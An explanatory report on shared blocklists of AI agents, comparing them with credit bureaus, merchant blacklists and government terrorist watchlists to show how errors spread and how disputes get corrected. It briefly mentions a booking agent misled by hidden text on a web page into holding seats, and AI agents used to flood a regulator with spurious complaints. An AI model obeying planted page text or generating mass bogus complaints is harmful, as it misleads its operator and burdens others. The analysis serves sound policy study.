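A wrong listing does more harm because the block stops the agent from disproving it by behaving well. Suppose an agent gives cause for complaint on 1% of its visits, which every site would tolerate. The sites pool their records and refuse any agent with complaints on more than 5% of its visits. The agent has a 17% chance of exceeding that limit through a complaint in its first 19 visits. If the complaint comes on the eighth visit, the agent has a complaint rate of one in eight. Another 92 clean visits would bring the rate down to 1%, but no site will let the agent make them. If the sites kept separate records, only one would block the agent over the same complaint, and the others would keep collecting evidence about it.

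Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, and each person picks whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop trying it and never find out they were wrong. Over a long enough period, this failure is more likely when everyone shares one record than when several groups keep their own.

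A little experimentation can keep one wrong report from turning into many refusals. Hedden and Raghavan note that large online platforms already experiment with what they show people. A site could experiment by letting a listed agent make a few small purchases. But that site would bear all the risk, while the other subscribers would share the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to try.

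Competition may break up a consensus in some markets. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied a freight market in which language models act as the shippers. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the models. Prices, capacities and ratings responded to the shippers' choices. A popular haulier can run out of lorries, for example, which sends customers elsewhere. Blocklists have no obvious equivalent, because a site can refuse any number of agents without running out of capacity.

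Even when a list keeper admits a mistake, the correction may reach fewer sites than the listing did. Say 1,000 sites block an agent, 600 through a live feed and 400 through a copy of the list in their own settings. When the list keeper withdraws the entry, only the 600 on the live feed stop blocking the agent. The other 400 have little reason to check for removals, since most customers they turn away just go elsewhere.

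Leftover blocks can also bring the listing back. If each of the 400 sites has a 1% chance each month of reporting the agent again only because the site already blocks it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will do so in a given month. The list keeper then receives what looks like new evidence but comes entirely from the report it withdrew.

### What if every site uses the same rule?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of their work concerns hiring. The best-known objection, developed by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, is that monoculture can shut the same people out of every opportunity. A rejection by one firm's flawed algorithm matters much less if the next firm uses a different one.

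*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, two sites might each wrongly refuse 1% of innocent agents. If their errors were unrelated, 0.01% of innocent agents would be refused by both. If the sites use the same list, both refuse the same 1%, and the measure is 100.

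In experiments on credit and census data, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. The two groups had almost identical overall error rates, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). In the image tests, models that shared one failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found overlapping failures in systems already in use, and that improving individual models mostly did not reduce them.

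Monoculture can also hurt the firms that adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes cases in which two firms each do better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, but because they lose the benefit of a second opinion, they hire weaker candidates on average than if both had kept their own methods.

Recent work is less pessimistic. Hedden and Raghavan, a co-author of that paper, now argue that the objection about exclusion fails for hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss of overall welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

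These replies give little reassurance about blocklists, because websites don't have a fixed number of places for agents. A site that refuses the travel firm's agent doesn't have to admit another one instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people when each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, and a blocklist works in much the same way.

They also argue that competition limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. A site could likewise win customers by admitting agents that others wrongly refuse. But the site probably has little incentive to investigate when the agent belongs to a six-person travel firm, whose business would hardly cover the cost. The incentive may be weaker still if AI models make the decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues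 in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rewards favoured choosing differently from one another, while human players varied theirs.

### When pooling reduces mistakes

Sharing is not a bad idea in itself. The table returns to the example of 20 sites that each wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent agents, and assumes that each also catches 30% of offenders. It shows what happens under different rules once every agent has visited every site. Under the two-flag rules, no site refuses an agent until at least two sites have flagged it.

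| Rule | Innocent agents that all 20 sites refuse, per 1,000 | Wrongful refusals, per 1,000 innocent agents | Offenders that all 20 sites refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site decides alone | Almost none | 20 | Almost none |
| Any one flag blocks everywhere | 20 | 396 | 99.9% |
| Two flags block everywhere, independent detectors | 0.2 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Two flags block everywhere, identical detectors | 1 | 20 | 30% |

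With independent detectors, the two-flag rule stops nearly all the offenders and causes fewer wrongful refusals than having no list. If each site also kept its own block while waiting for a second flag, there would be about 23 wrongful refusals instead of 4, still far below 396. With identical detectors, the second flag adds no information. The list causes as many wrongful refusals as the sites did separately, but they all fall on the same few agents.

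In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. The firms did worst when they all relied on a single estimate, better when each had its own, and best when they shared an average of everyone's estimates. A blocklist that passes on one site's verdict resembles the single estimate. To resemble the average, it would have to collect what many sites saw, including their good experiences. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) similarly argue that enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse a mistaken cascade if people can see one another's evidence as well as their decisions.

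Pooling therefore helps when a second report adds new evidence. A useful test is whether the second site would have reported the agent without knowing about the first report, and whether its evidence could have cleared the agent instead. Sites that report independently can still fail the second part. If the page with the hidden text had sent the booking agent to two ticket sites, both could have reported it honestly and independently. The list keeper would then have had two accurate accounts of the seat holds, but no better reason to think that the travel firm was a tout.

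## What do credit bureaus and merchant lists show about correcting errors?

A credit bureau keeps something close to a shared list. Lenders report how their customers have behaved, and other lenders act on those reports about people they have never met. Unlike a blocklist, a bureau also records good conduct, such as loans repaid on time. But bureaus have been making and correcting mistakes about individuals for decades, and there are good measurements of this in the United States. The lists that banks and card companies keep of customers they have dropped work more like a blocklist of agents, but less is public about them.

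### How a file gets the wrong person's debts

Much of the evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep files on about 200 million people. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and other reporters voluntarily send them records. Each record includes identifying details such as a name, address, birth date or Social Security number, and the bureau puts all the records it believes belong to one person into one file.

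A Social Security number should identify whose record it is, but reporters often leave it out or mistype it. The bureaus therefore accept a number that doesn't quite match if the other details match well enough. Seven matching digits out of nine are enough, according to *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), a paper from the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group. Any given number matches 2,997 others in at least seven digits. Few people with such similar numbers will also share a name and an address, but a father and son might, and siblings who got their numbers together may differ only in the last digit. When the bureau guesses wrong, one person's debts end up in another's file, which the industry calls a mixed file. The group wants bureaus to match all nine digits, which would prevent many mixed files but leave some real debts off the right person's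 report.

Matching on names alone is much worse. TransUnion used to sell businesses an extra check that compared only a customer's first and last name with the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to a customer named Sergio Ramirez because the check flagged him as a "potential match". Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files.

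In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could seek damages for the false alerts in their credit files. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses during the seven months at issue. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because their alerts stayed in TransUnion's own files. A false flag on an AI agent may also do little harm until a subscriber reads it, but a subscriber to a live feed could read it within seconds.

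TransUnion created the error by attaching someone else's Treasury listing to Ramirez. A list of agents can avoid this mistake when it can identify them by signing key, because different operators should never share a key, even if they share a name. Agents that don't sign could still be misidentified if subscribers match them by company name or software label instead.

### How a dispute travels

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to contest what a bureau holds about them. Congress wrote it for individuals, and how far it reaches agents or their operators is a separate legal question. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Act alongside the FTC. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the bureau and the reporter. A dispute sent to a bureau goes through these steps:

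1. The consumer explains what is wrong and encloses copies of any evidence.
2. Within five business days, the bureau passes the dispute to the reporter.
3. The reporter investigates and tells the bureau whether it stands by the record.
4. The bureau corrects or deletes anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. It has 30 days from receiving the dispute, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information in the meantime.
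5. The bureau sends the consumer the result within another five business days.

The Act also requires a reporter that finds its own record wrong to correct it at every national bureau to which it sent the record. If the consumer asks, the bureau must also tell companies that received the old report in the past six months about the correction. A bureau can do this because it logs who has bought each report, but the keeper of a blocklist that anyone can download doesn't know who has copies.

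A bureau may restore an item it deleted after a dispute only if the reporter first certifies that the item is complete and accurate. The bureau must then notify the consumer in writing within five business days, give the reporter's name and address, and explain the right to add a statement disputing the item.

In practice, the investigation in step 3 can be minimal. The National Consumer Law Center says bureaus do little more than upload the dispute, send the reporter a two- or three-digit code for the type of complaint, and accept whatever comes back. According to the FTC, the process improved in 2013, when the industry rebuilt its system so that reporters receive the consumer's documents and must review them. Staffing is still a constraint. According to ProPublica (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, TransUnion had 171 workers answering disputes that covered 38 million items in 2021. If those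 workers had handled every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

The National Consumer Law Center complains that federal courts excuse credit bureaus from resolving a dispute if the bureaus can call it "legal", or if the supposed error isn't "objective and verifiable". In a Florida case it describes, a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft, yet the bureau and the lender kept the fraudulent account on the victim's report, and the court found neither liable. The travel firm could have the same problem. It admits that its agent held 340 seats and disputes only that this made the agent a seat hoarder, so a list keeper that corrected only plain errors of fact would leave the listing unchanged.

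### How often the reports are wrong

Congress ordered the FTC to find out how accurate credit reports are. For its main study, completed in 2012, the bureaus supplied a random sample of 174,680 people. Those with low scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have errors, so the researchers sent them extra invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. In the end, 1,001 people took part.

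A researcher went through each participant's three reports with them by phone and drafted a dispute letter for any mistake that could affect a credit score. Participants mailed the letters themselves so the bureaus couldn't tell that the disputes were part of a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled the disputed reports again, and FICO, whose score most lenders use, recalculated the scores.

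| Result | People out of 1,001 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one error that might affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5% |

More than half of the 129 people had their score change by fewer than 20 points, and only about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points, according to the FTC. The most common errors involved accounts such as credit cards, followed by debts in collection. In over 80% of the disputes about collections, the participant said the debt belonged to someone else.

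The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, but a change doesn't prove there was an error. Because a bureau must delete what it can't verify, it may have removed some accurate items when a reporter had lost its paperwork or failed to answer. On the other hand, 56 people disputed items and got no change, and 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. Some of them were probably right about the items that weren't changed. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the reporter or the bureau had caused an error.

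The industry reads the FTC's results more favourably. In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) compare them with a 2011 study that their own research group, PERC, carried out with funding from the credit bureaus' trade association. Both studies found some error in about a fifth to a quarter of reports. But correcting the errors raised the score by 25 points or more in only 2% of reports in the FTC's study and about 1% in PERC's. Turner and colleagues conclude that errors are fairly common but costly ones are rare.

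They also object to mixing up rates per report with rates per person. If two people in ten each have an error in one of their three reports, 20% of the people are affected but under 7% of the reports. Both figures are correct, and which one is more useful depends on who uses the reports. The FTC prefers the rate per person because lenders often look at reports from all three bureaus. The rate per agent is likewise more useful when an agent must get past several blocklists, since one wrong entry on any of them may keep it out.

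Later figures are weaker evidence. The National Consumer Law Center says Consumer Reports found similar percentages in 2021 and 2024, but in those studies volunteers checked their own reports, and the errors they believed they found were not tested through actual disputes.

### What happened to the people who lost

A year after the first disputes, the FTC's researchers tried to contact the 179 people who still had at least one disputed item unchanged, and reached 121. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, but half of them planned to drop it. Their most common reason was that the item wasn't important enough or that they had lost interest, followed by lack of time.

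Of the 121, 49 said the bureau had never told them the outcome. Another 56 remembered being told, but about half of them said they had received no explanation. People forget letters or throw them away as junk, so some of these notices probably did arrive. The FTC still told the bureaus to review how they notify people. Half of those who still thought their report was wrong gave up, so a list keeper shouldn't take silence as an admission. But the 37 who changed their minds show that an honest person can also dispute an accurate record.

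More encouragingly, the follow-up found that deleted items rarely came back. The researchers pulled new reports for 202 people who had won a change, and a deleted item had returned for only two of them. Counted by item, two out of 864 had come back. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be much above 3% of people. In a 2005 government survey, 13% of those who had got an item removed said that it later reappeared. The FTC's figure is more reliable because the researchers compared the actual reports.

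In one of the two cases, the bureau had removed a debt in collection from a man's report, which would have raised his score from 576 to 607 and over a lending threshold. A year later the debt was back, its balance had grown from $487 to $817, and his score had lost the gain. He said that nobody had told him the debt was back and that complaining again would be a waste of time.

The FTC had expected errors to return only rarely because of a 1996 change in the law. Before the change, the duty to fix errors fell mainly on the bureaus, and a reporter could send the same bad record again. Since 1996, reporters have had to correct the record, delete it or permanently block it in their own systems. A similar duty on sites that report agents would help keep leftover blocks from reviving a withdrawn listing.

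### A flood of complaints

People who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and asks for a reply. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that complaints rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million concerned credit or other consumer reports. These are counts of complaints rather than people, and someone with one error may complain about all three bureaus and the lender in a single session.

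The CFPB blames much of the growth on abuse. Credit-repair firms charge customers to challenge negative records, including accurate ones, and social media personalities encourage their followers to file complaints. The agency also says that language models and "AI Agents" let bad actors flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints, though it doesn't estimate how many these tools wrote.

Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, roughly 8% of those they received. A single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns. People often complain about all three bureaus at once, so it's unlikely that nearly all the fraudulent complaints went to one of them. The number of returns may reflect how that bureau labels complaints more than how many were fake.

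The bureaus' results for consumers have also diverged. According to ProPublica's analysis of CFPB data, Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's stayed mostly steady. In one anonymous case, a Texan complained to all three about the same fraudulent account, and only Equifax provided relief. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to another internal channel for review, and Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints.

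The CFPB says the three bureaus together granted relief on 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because complaints were rising so fast. If Experian granted relief on almost none, the other two bureaus must have granted it on nearly all of the 2.1 million.

More junk complaints would lower the rate of relief, but that doesn't explain why Equifax avoided the drop. One possible reason is that Equifax had settled with the CFPB in January 2025, paying $15 million and agreeing to fix its dispute process under supervision. The CFPB dropped its plans for a similar case against TransUnion after the change of administration. This evidence is only suggestive, because the settlement didn't specifically cover complaints made through the CFPB, and the agency says that companies have used different definitions of relief.

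In 2026 the CFPB began to restrict its complaint channel. Since February, people have had to click through three extra pages of warnings before they can complain (Bloomberg Government, *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database*, 2026). They must also attest that they have already disputed the error with a credit bureau (JD Supra, *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*). In June the CFPB announced two-factor login, plans to check addresses, and common definitions for companies' replies. In August it said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their problems because they were one-sided (Berry, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, 2026).

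Consumer groups object to the warnings most of all. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), Chi Chi Wu argues that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to go to a credit bureau first. Other advocates there say the changes will frighten people off and deprive state regulators of an early warning. Jacobs (2026) reports in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* that the published accounts had also helped journalists, including on several ProPublica stories.

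Asking people to try the bureau first is reasonable, but somebody has to establish whether they did. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that about 90% of complainants said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually confirmed more earlier disputes than consumers claimed. A rule that depends on whether someone has already tried the bureau will therefore produce different results at different bureaus.

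### When software files the disputes

Operators of AI agents could easily have software contest every listing as soon as it appears. That would help honest operators who might otherwise give up, as many participants in the FTC's study did. It would also make the fact that a listing is disputed much less informative.

Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, 100 of them wrong, and that when disputing an entry takes effort, half of the wrongly listed parties and 5% of the real offenders do it. That makes 95 disputes, 50 of them justified. Once software disputes every entry, there are 1,000 disputes, 100 of them justified. If the list keeper has the staff to examine only 95 cases and picks them at random, it will reach about ten of the wrongly listed parties instead of 50.

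Credit bureaus have tried throwing out complaints that look mass-produced. According to the CFPB (2023), they failed to review most complaints in 2021 because they suspected, without substantiating it, that third parties were involved. Reported relief fell from nearly 25% of complaints to below 2%. Mondaq's *Credit Reporting* notes that bureaus' software has also rejected batches of complaints that share phrases, which is a problem for honest people who use ChatGPT to write theirs.

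Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed, appears to have been caught by such a filter. Her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score had fallen by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. Her fourth attempt was a certified letter with a statement from the loan's account manager that she wasn't responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026, and TransUnion settled shortly after the story appeared, according to a follow-up by ProPublica (2026).

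A list keeper for agents has an easier way to check who is writing. If a listing names a signing key, the operator can sign its dispute with the same key. This wouldn't work for unsigned agents, and someone who stole the key could sign too, but the keeper wouldn't have to guess from writing style. The keeper could also open one case per listing, however many messages arrive, and reopen a closed case only for new evidence. Its workload would then depend on how many listings it had published, which it controls, rather than on how many messages software can produce.

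### Lists that shut businesses out

Three older lists resemble a blocklist more than a credit file does, because they mainly record bad conduct. MATCH is Mastercard's list of merchants whose card-processing accounts a bank has closed. ChexSystems collects reports from US banks about accounts that customers have misused. Cifas is a British nonprofit whose members share cases of suspected fraud in its National Fraud Database.

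| List | Who can add an entry | How long it usually lasts | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | The bank that handled the merchant's card payments | Five years | In general, only the bank that added it |
| ChexSystems | Banks and credit unions | Five years | The bank that reported it, or ChexSystems if a dispute shows that it is wrong or nobody can verify it |
| Cifas | Member organisations, including banks, insurers and phone companies | Up to six years | The member that filed it, or Cifas after a review |

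MATCH offers the least protection. A bank that drops a merchant for one of the reasons in Mastercard's rules must add that merchant to the list within days, and other banks must check the list before they take on a new merchant. Mastercard doesn't verify the entries. Each bank decides whether to accept a listed merchant, but many simply refuse, which can leave a business unable to accept cards.

A small firm can meet the criteria without any fraud. One ground for listing is excessive chargebacks, which are payments that a cardholder's bank reverses. A merchant qualifies if, in a single month, chargebacks exceed 1% of its Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. If the travel firm sold 200 trips in a month and three customers reversed payments of $1,700 each after an airline collapsed, it would exceed both limits. If its bank then closed the account, the firm would go on the list, and normally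 only that bank could remove it. The bank would no longer want the firm as a customer and would gain nothing from admitting a mistake.

ChexSystems mostly affects individuals, including people who run a business from a personal account. It falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so a wrongly listed customer has the same right to an investigation as someone with an error on a credit report. Paying off an overdrawn account doesn't by itself remove an accurate entry, though the bank should mark the debt as paid.

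Cifas asks more of the members that file entries. A member needs enough evidence to confidently report the case to the police, and other members are supposed to investigate further when they find an entry, rather than refuse automatically. Someone who disputes an entry complains first to the member that filed it and can then ask Cifas to review the case. If the member is a bank, the customer can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can order the bank to remove the entry. A merchant on MATCH has no equivalent and may have to sue the bank that dropped it.

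## What do government watchlists show about secret listings?

Unlike credit bureaus, which must show people their own files, the US government usually won't tell people whether they are on its terrorist watchlist. The watchlist otherwise works much like a blocklist of agents, with federal agencies reporting people and an FBI centre keeping the list. Two decades of lawsuits and audits show what happens to mistakes when the people affected can't see them.

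### How a name gets onto the list

The government created the list in March 2004 by merging separate agencies' lists, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how names reach it now:

1. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone. Nominations linked to international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger classified database. Only the FBI can nominate people for purely domestic terrorism.
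2. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, accepts or rejects the nomination. The record must contain enough detail for a screener to recognise the person.
3. The centre exports the record to other agencies, which use it to screen people.

A person can be put on the watchlist on reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism, have been, or intend to be. They don't have to be charged or convicted. The No Fly List is a smaller list within the watchlist, and it also requires that the person pose a threat, for instance to an aircraft, or be capable of carrying out a violent attack. Most other listed people can fly but may face extra screening. People in another group, the "watchlist exceptions", don't meet the reasonable suspicion standard and are listed because of their links to suspects.

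The exports go to officials who decide on visas and passports, to police forces, and to the Defense Department for access to military bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. The 2019 court case *Elhady v. Kable* revealed that the government also shares the list with more than 60 foreign governments. A US agency can correct its own copy, but it can't make a foreign government do the same.

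The U.S. terrorism watchlist originally had about 120,000 names. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) gives 1.16 million for 2017 and, citing CBS, about 2 million for 2023. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, counted just over one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The board's count is probably more reliable because its members could examine government records.

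The Trump administration has since widened the pool of suspects by designating drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports that border officers were on course for 12,292 encounters with "known or suspected terrorists" in 2026, a sixteenfold rise attributed to those designations. Because the label now covers quite different conduct, the figure doesn't show whether terrorism has increased.

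Oversight has since weakened. Days after the board published its report, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. Nojeim (2025), in *Surveillance Without Scrutiny*, called this a purge and warned that it could have major consequences.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

In 2004 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian citizen, was working on a doctorate in construction engineering at Stanford. An FBI agent nominated her to several watchlists for reasons that, according to Courthouse News, nobody has stated publicly. She belonged to a professional organisation called Jemaah Islah Malaysia, and The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred* notes that the organisation's name resembles that of the terrorist group Jemaah Islamiyah.

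The agent put her on the No Fly List by mistake. The nomination form asked him to tick the databases in which she should *not* appear, and he ticked the ones in which she should. One of her expert witnesses, writing for Just Security, called the form's design rather odd.

On January 2, 2005, police handcuffed and detained Ibrahim when she arrived at San Francisco airport in a wheelchair to fly to Hawaii. Officials let her fly the next day, but the State Department then revoked her student visa, and she still had not been able to return to the United States when the court ruled in 2014, according to Midpage. The trial court found that the error had spread through other agencies' databases and led to the loss of her visa, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. Judge William Alsup compared the error to a bad credit report that never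 goes away.

She sued in 2006. The government won an early dismissal on the ground that she was in the wrong court, and for years it resisted handing over evidence. An appeals court opinion, reproduced by the Justice Department, describes "stubborn opposition at every turn". LexisNexis' *DOJ Cries 'Terror' in Visa Lawsuit to Cover Up FBI Blunder* (2014) reports that the case went to the appeals court twice before trial and took $3.8 million worth of lawyers' time.

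Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014) quotes Alsup's finding that the agent learned of his mistake only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, eight years after he made it. In January 2014, after a five-day trial, Alsup ruled that Ibrahim had never posed a threat, which the government had conceded by then. He ordered agencies to trace the 2004 error through their records and correct it.

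A very simple check might have prevented this. If the list keeper had told the agent in plain words, "You have barred this woman from flying", he would probably have noticed the mistake at once. Ibrahim couldn't have spotted it herself because she never saw the form.

Correcting the form didn't fully clear her either. Court records show that in 2009 officials had put her back on the main watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard. An outsider therefore couldn't tell which of her later troubles came from the error on the form and which came from this separate decision, which nobody would explain.

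### What the auditors found

The Inspector General's audits show that Ibrahim's listing had an unusual cause, but stale and uncorrected records were common. For the 2009 audit, investigators reviewed 216 terrorism investigations in Miami, Los Angeles and Minneapolis. The FBI had closed 85 of them and should generally then have taken the subjects off the list. It was slow to do so in 72% of cases and took two months on average, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI terrorist watch list errors cited*. One FBI agent thought someone else had already removed the names, and another must have forgotten to send in the form.

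Courthouse News (2009) gives further results from the same audit:

| What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Records that needed a change | The FBI failed to make it in 67% of cases |
| People who should have come off the list | The FBI failed to remove 8% |
| 68,669 identities on the list in February 2008 | 35% rested on outdated information |

In one case the FBI kept a person on the list five years too long. An outdated record doesn't necessarily name an innocent person, so the 35% isn't a rate of false flags. The audit also found that the FBI had failed to list about 15% of the suspects it should have, and that 12 people travelled into or out of the country while missing from the list.

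The FBI said it had addressed all 16 of the audit's recommendations, and a second audit in 2014 found much improvement. But removal was still slower than listing. For people the FBI wasn't investigating itself, it took 44 business days to add a name and about 78 days to remove one, according to Courthouse News. The Washington Times (2014) reports that the Inspector General blamed "redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters. Officials may also have less incentive to remove names than to add them, since they may face an inquiry for failing to list a terrorist but rarely hear about failing to remove a student.

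More recent reviews suggest that the maintenance problem persists. In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations, including that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) every year. By August, agencies had carried out one of them. A House bill from that month would require the Department of Homeland Security to check its own new nominations for errors and audit those of US persons annually, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

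The list keeper also knows too little about how its subscribers use the list. In a 2026 report, GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently state and local police report encounters with listed people. Without those reports, the FBI can't tell how often police stop someone because of a record, or how often they stop the wrong person.

### Complaining about a list you can't see

Travellers who have trouble at an airport or border can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). US persons sent it roughly 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Most were unrelated to the watchlist. Random screening, for example, looks much the same to a passenger as screening caused by a listing.

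GAO found that 289 inquiries, or 1.5%, did involve the watchlist:

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Not on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 88 of the 268 listed people who complained were removed, or about a third. That share can't be taken as the error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain, and officials also remove people who were correctly listed but whose circumstances have changed. Still, regular reviews hadn't removed any of those 88 people before their complaints led to reviews that did.

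The programme has a sensible remedy for the 21. Travellers can get a redress number to enter when booking, so that screeners stop confusing them with the listed person. Customs officers can likewise save an override in their own system. Both measures let an innocent namesake through without removing the suspect from the list.

A lawsuit can also prompt a review. If someone sues after complaining to DHS TRIP about a watchlist matter, the Threat Screening Center asks the relevant agencies for updates within ten days, and the person may come off the list as a result. In 2025, GAO was still urging the agencies to set overall deadlines for ordinary complaints. This difference favours people who can afford a lawyer.

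### The fight over notice and reasons

For years, DHS TRIP answered complaints with letters that neither confirmed nor denied a listing. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents who had been unable to board flights challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that the procedure violated their constitutional right to due process. People who don't know what they are accused of can't rebut it, and their complaints might not address whatever worried the government. Brown ordered officials to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the No Fly List and, as far as security allowed, why. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they weren't on the list.

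Since the government revised the procedure in 2015, a US person who can't board a flight because of the No Fly List can learn that they are listed, ask for the reasons and respond with evidence. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then decides whether to keep them on the list, remove or downgrade them, or send the case back to the screening centre. The right to learn of a listing covers only the No Fly List, so someone whom border officers search on every trip still isn't told whether they are on a watchlist.

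Few people have used the later stages. In the 22 months GAO examined, nine people asked for more information. Officials downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person took a case to the final stage and stayed on the list.

Four of the original plaintiffs, who were still listed, argued in *Kashem v. Barr* that the new procedure was inadequate because the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence and refused a live hearing where they could question witnesses. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the procedure was constitutionally adequate in their cases, given the national security interests at stake. Together, the two rulings established that giving no explanation was unlawful but that a partial one could be enough.

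*FBI v. Fikre* concerned what happens after the government removes someone from the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, says that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, told him he was on the list, and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He refused, and sued in 2013. In 2016 the government told him he was no longer listed and asked the courts to end the case. An official later declared that the government would not relist him "based on the currently available information".

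The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that this wasn't enough to end the lawsuit. The government hadn't explained why it listed Fikre or why it removed him, so it hadn't shown that it wouldn't list him again for doing the same things. The justices did not decide whether his account was true or whether the original listing was lawful. An unexplained removal creates the same practical problem on any list, because the person doesn't know what to avoid and a future list keeper may not know that the old accusation failed.

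### The UN list, where names are public

The United Nations Security Council publishes the names on its al-Qaida sanctions list because banks around the world need to know whose assets to freeze. For years, however, listed people had no independent body to complain to.

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets days later. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a real chance to answer it. The court gave the EU three months to fix this. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him listed.

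He sued again. In 2013 the court held that at least one of the stated reasons must be supported by enough evidence, and none was. Judges could examine secret evidence privately if necessary, but the EU had none to show them. Like a blocklist subscriber, it had relied on another body's list, and it couldn't support the entry when challenged.

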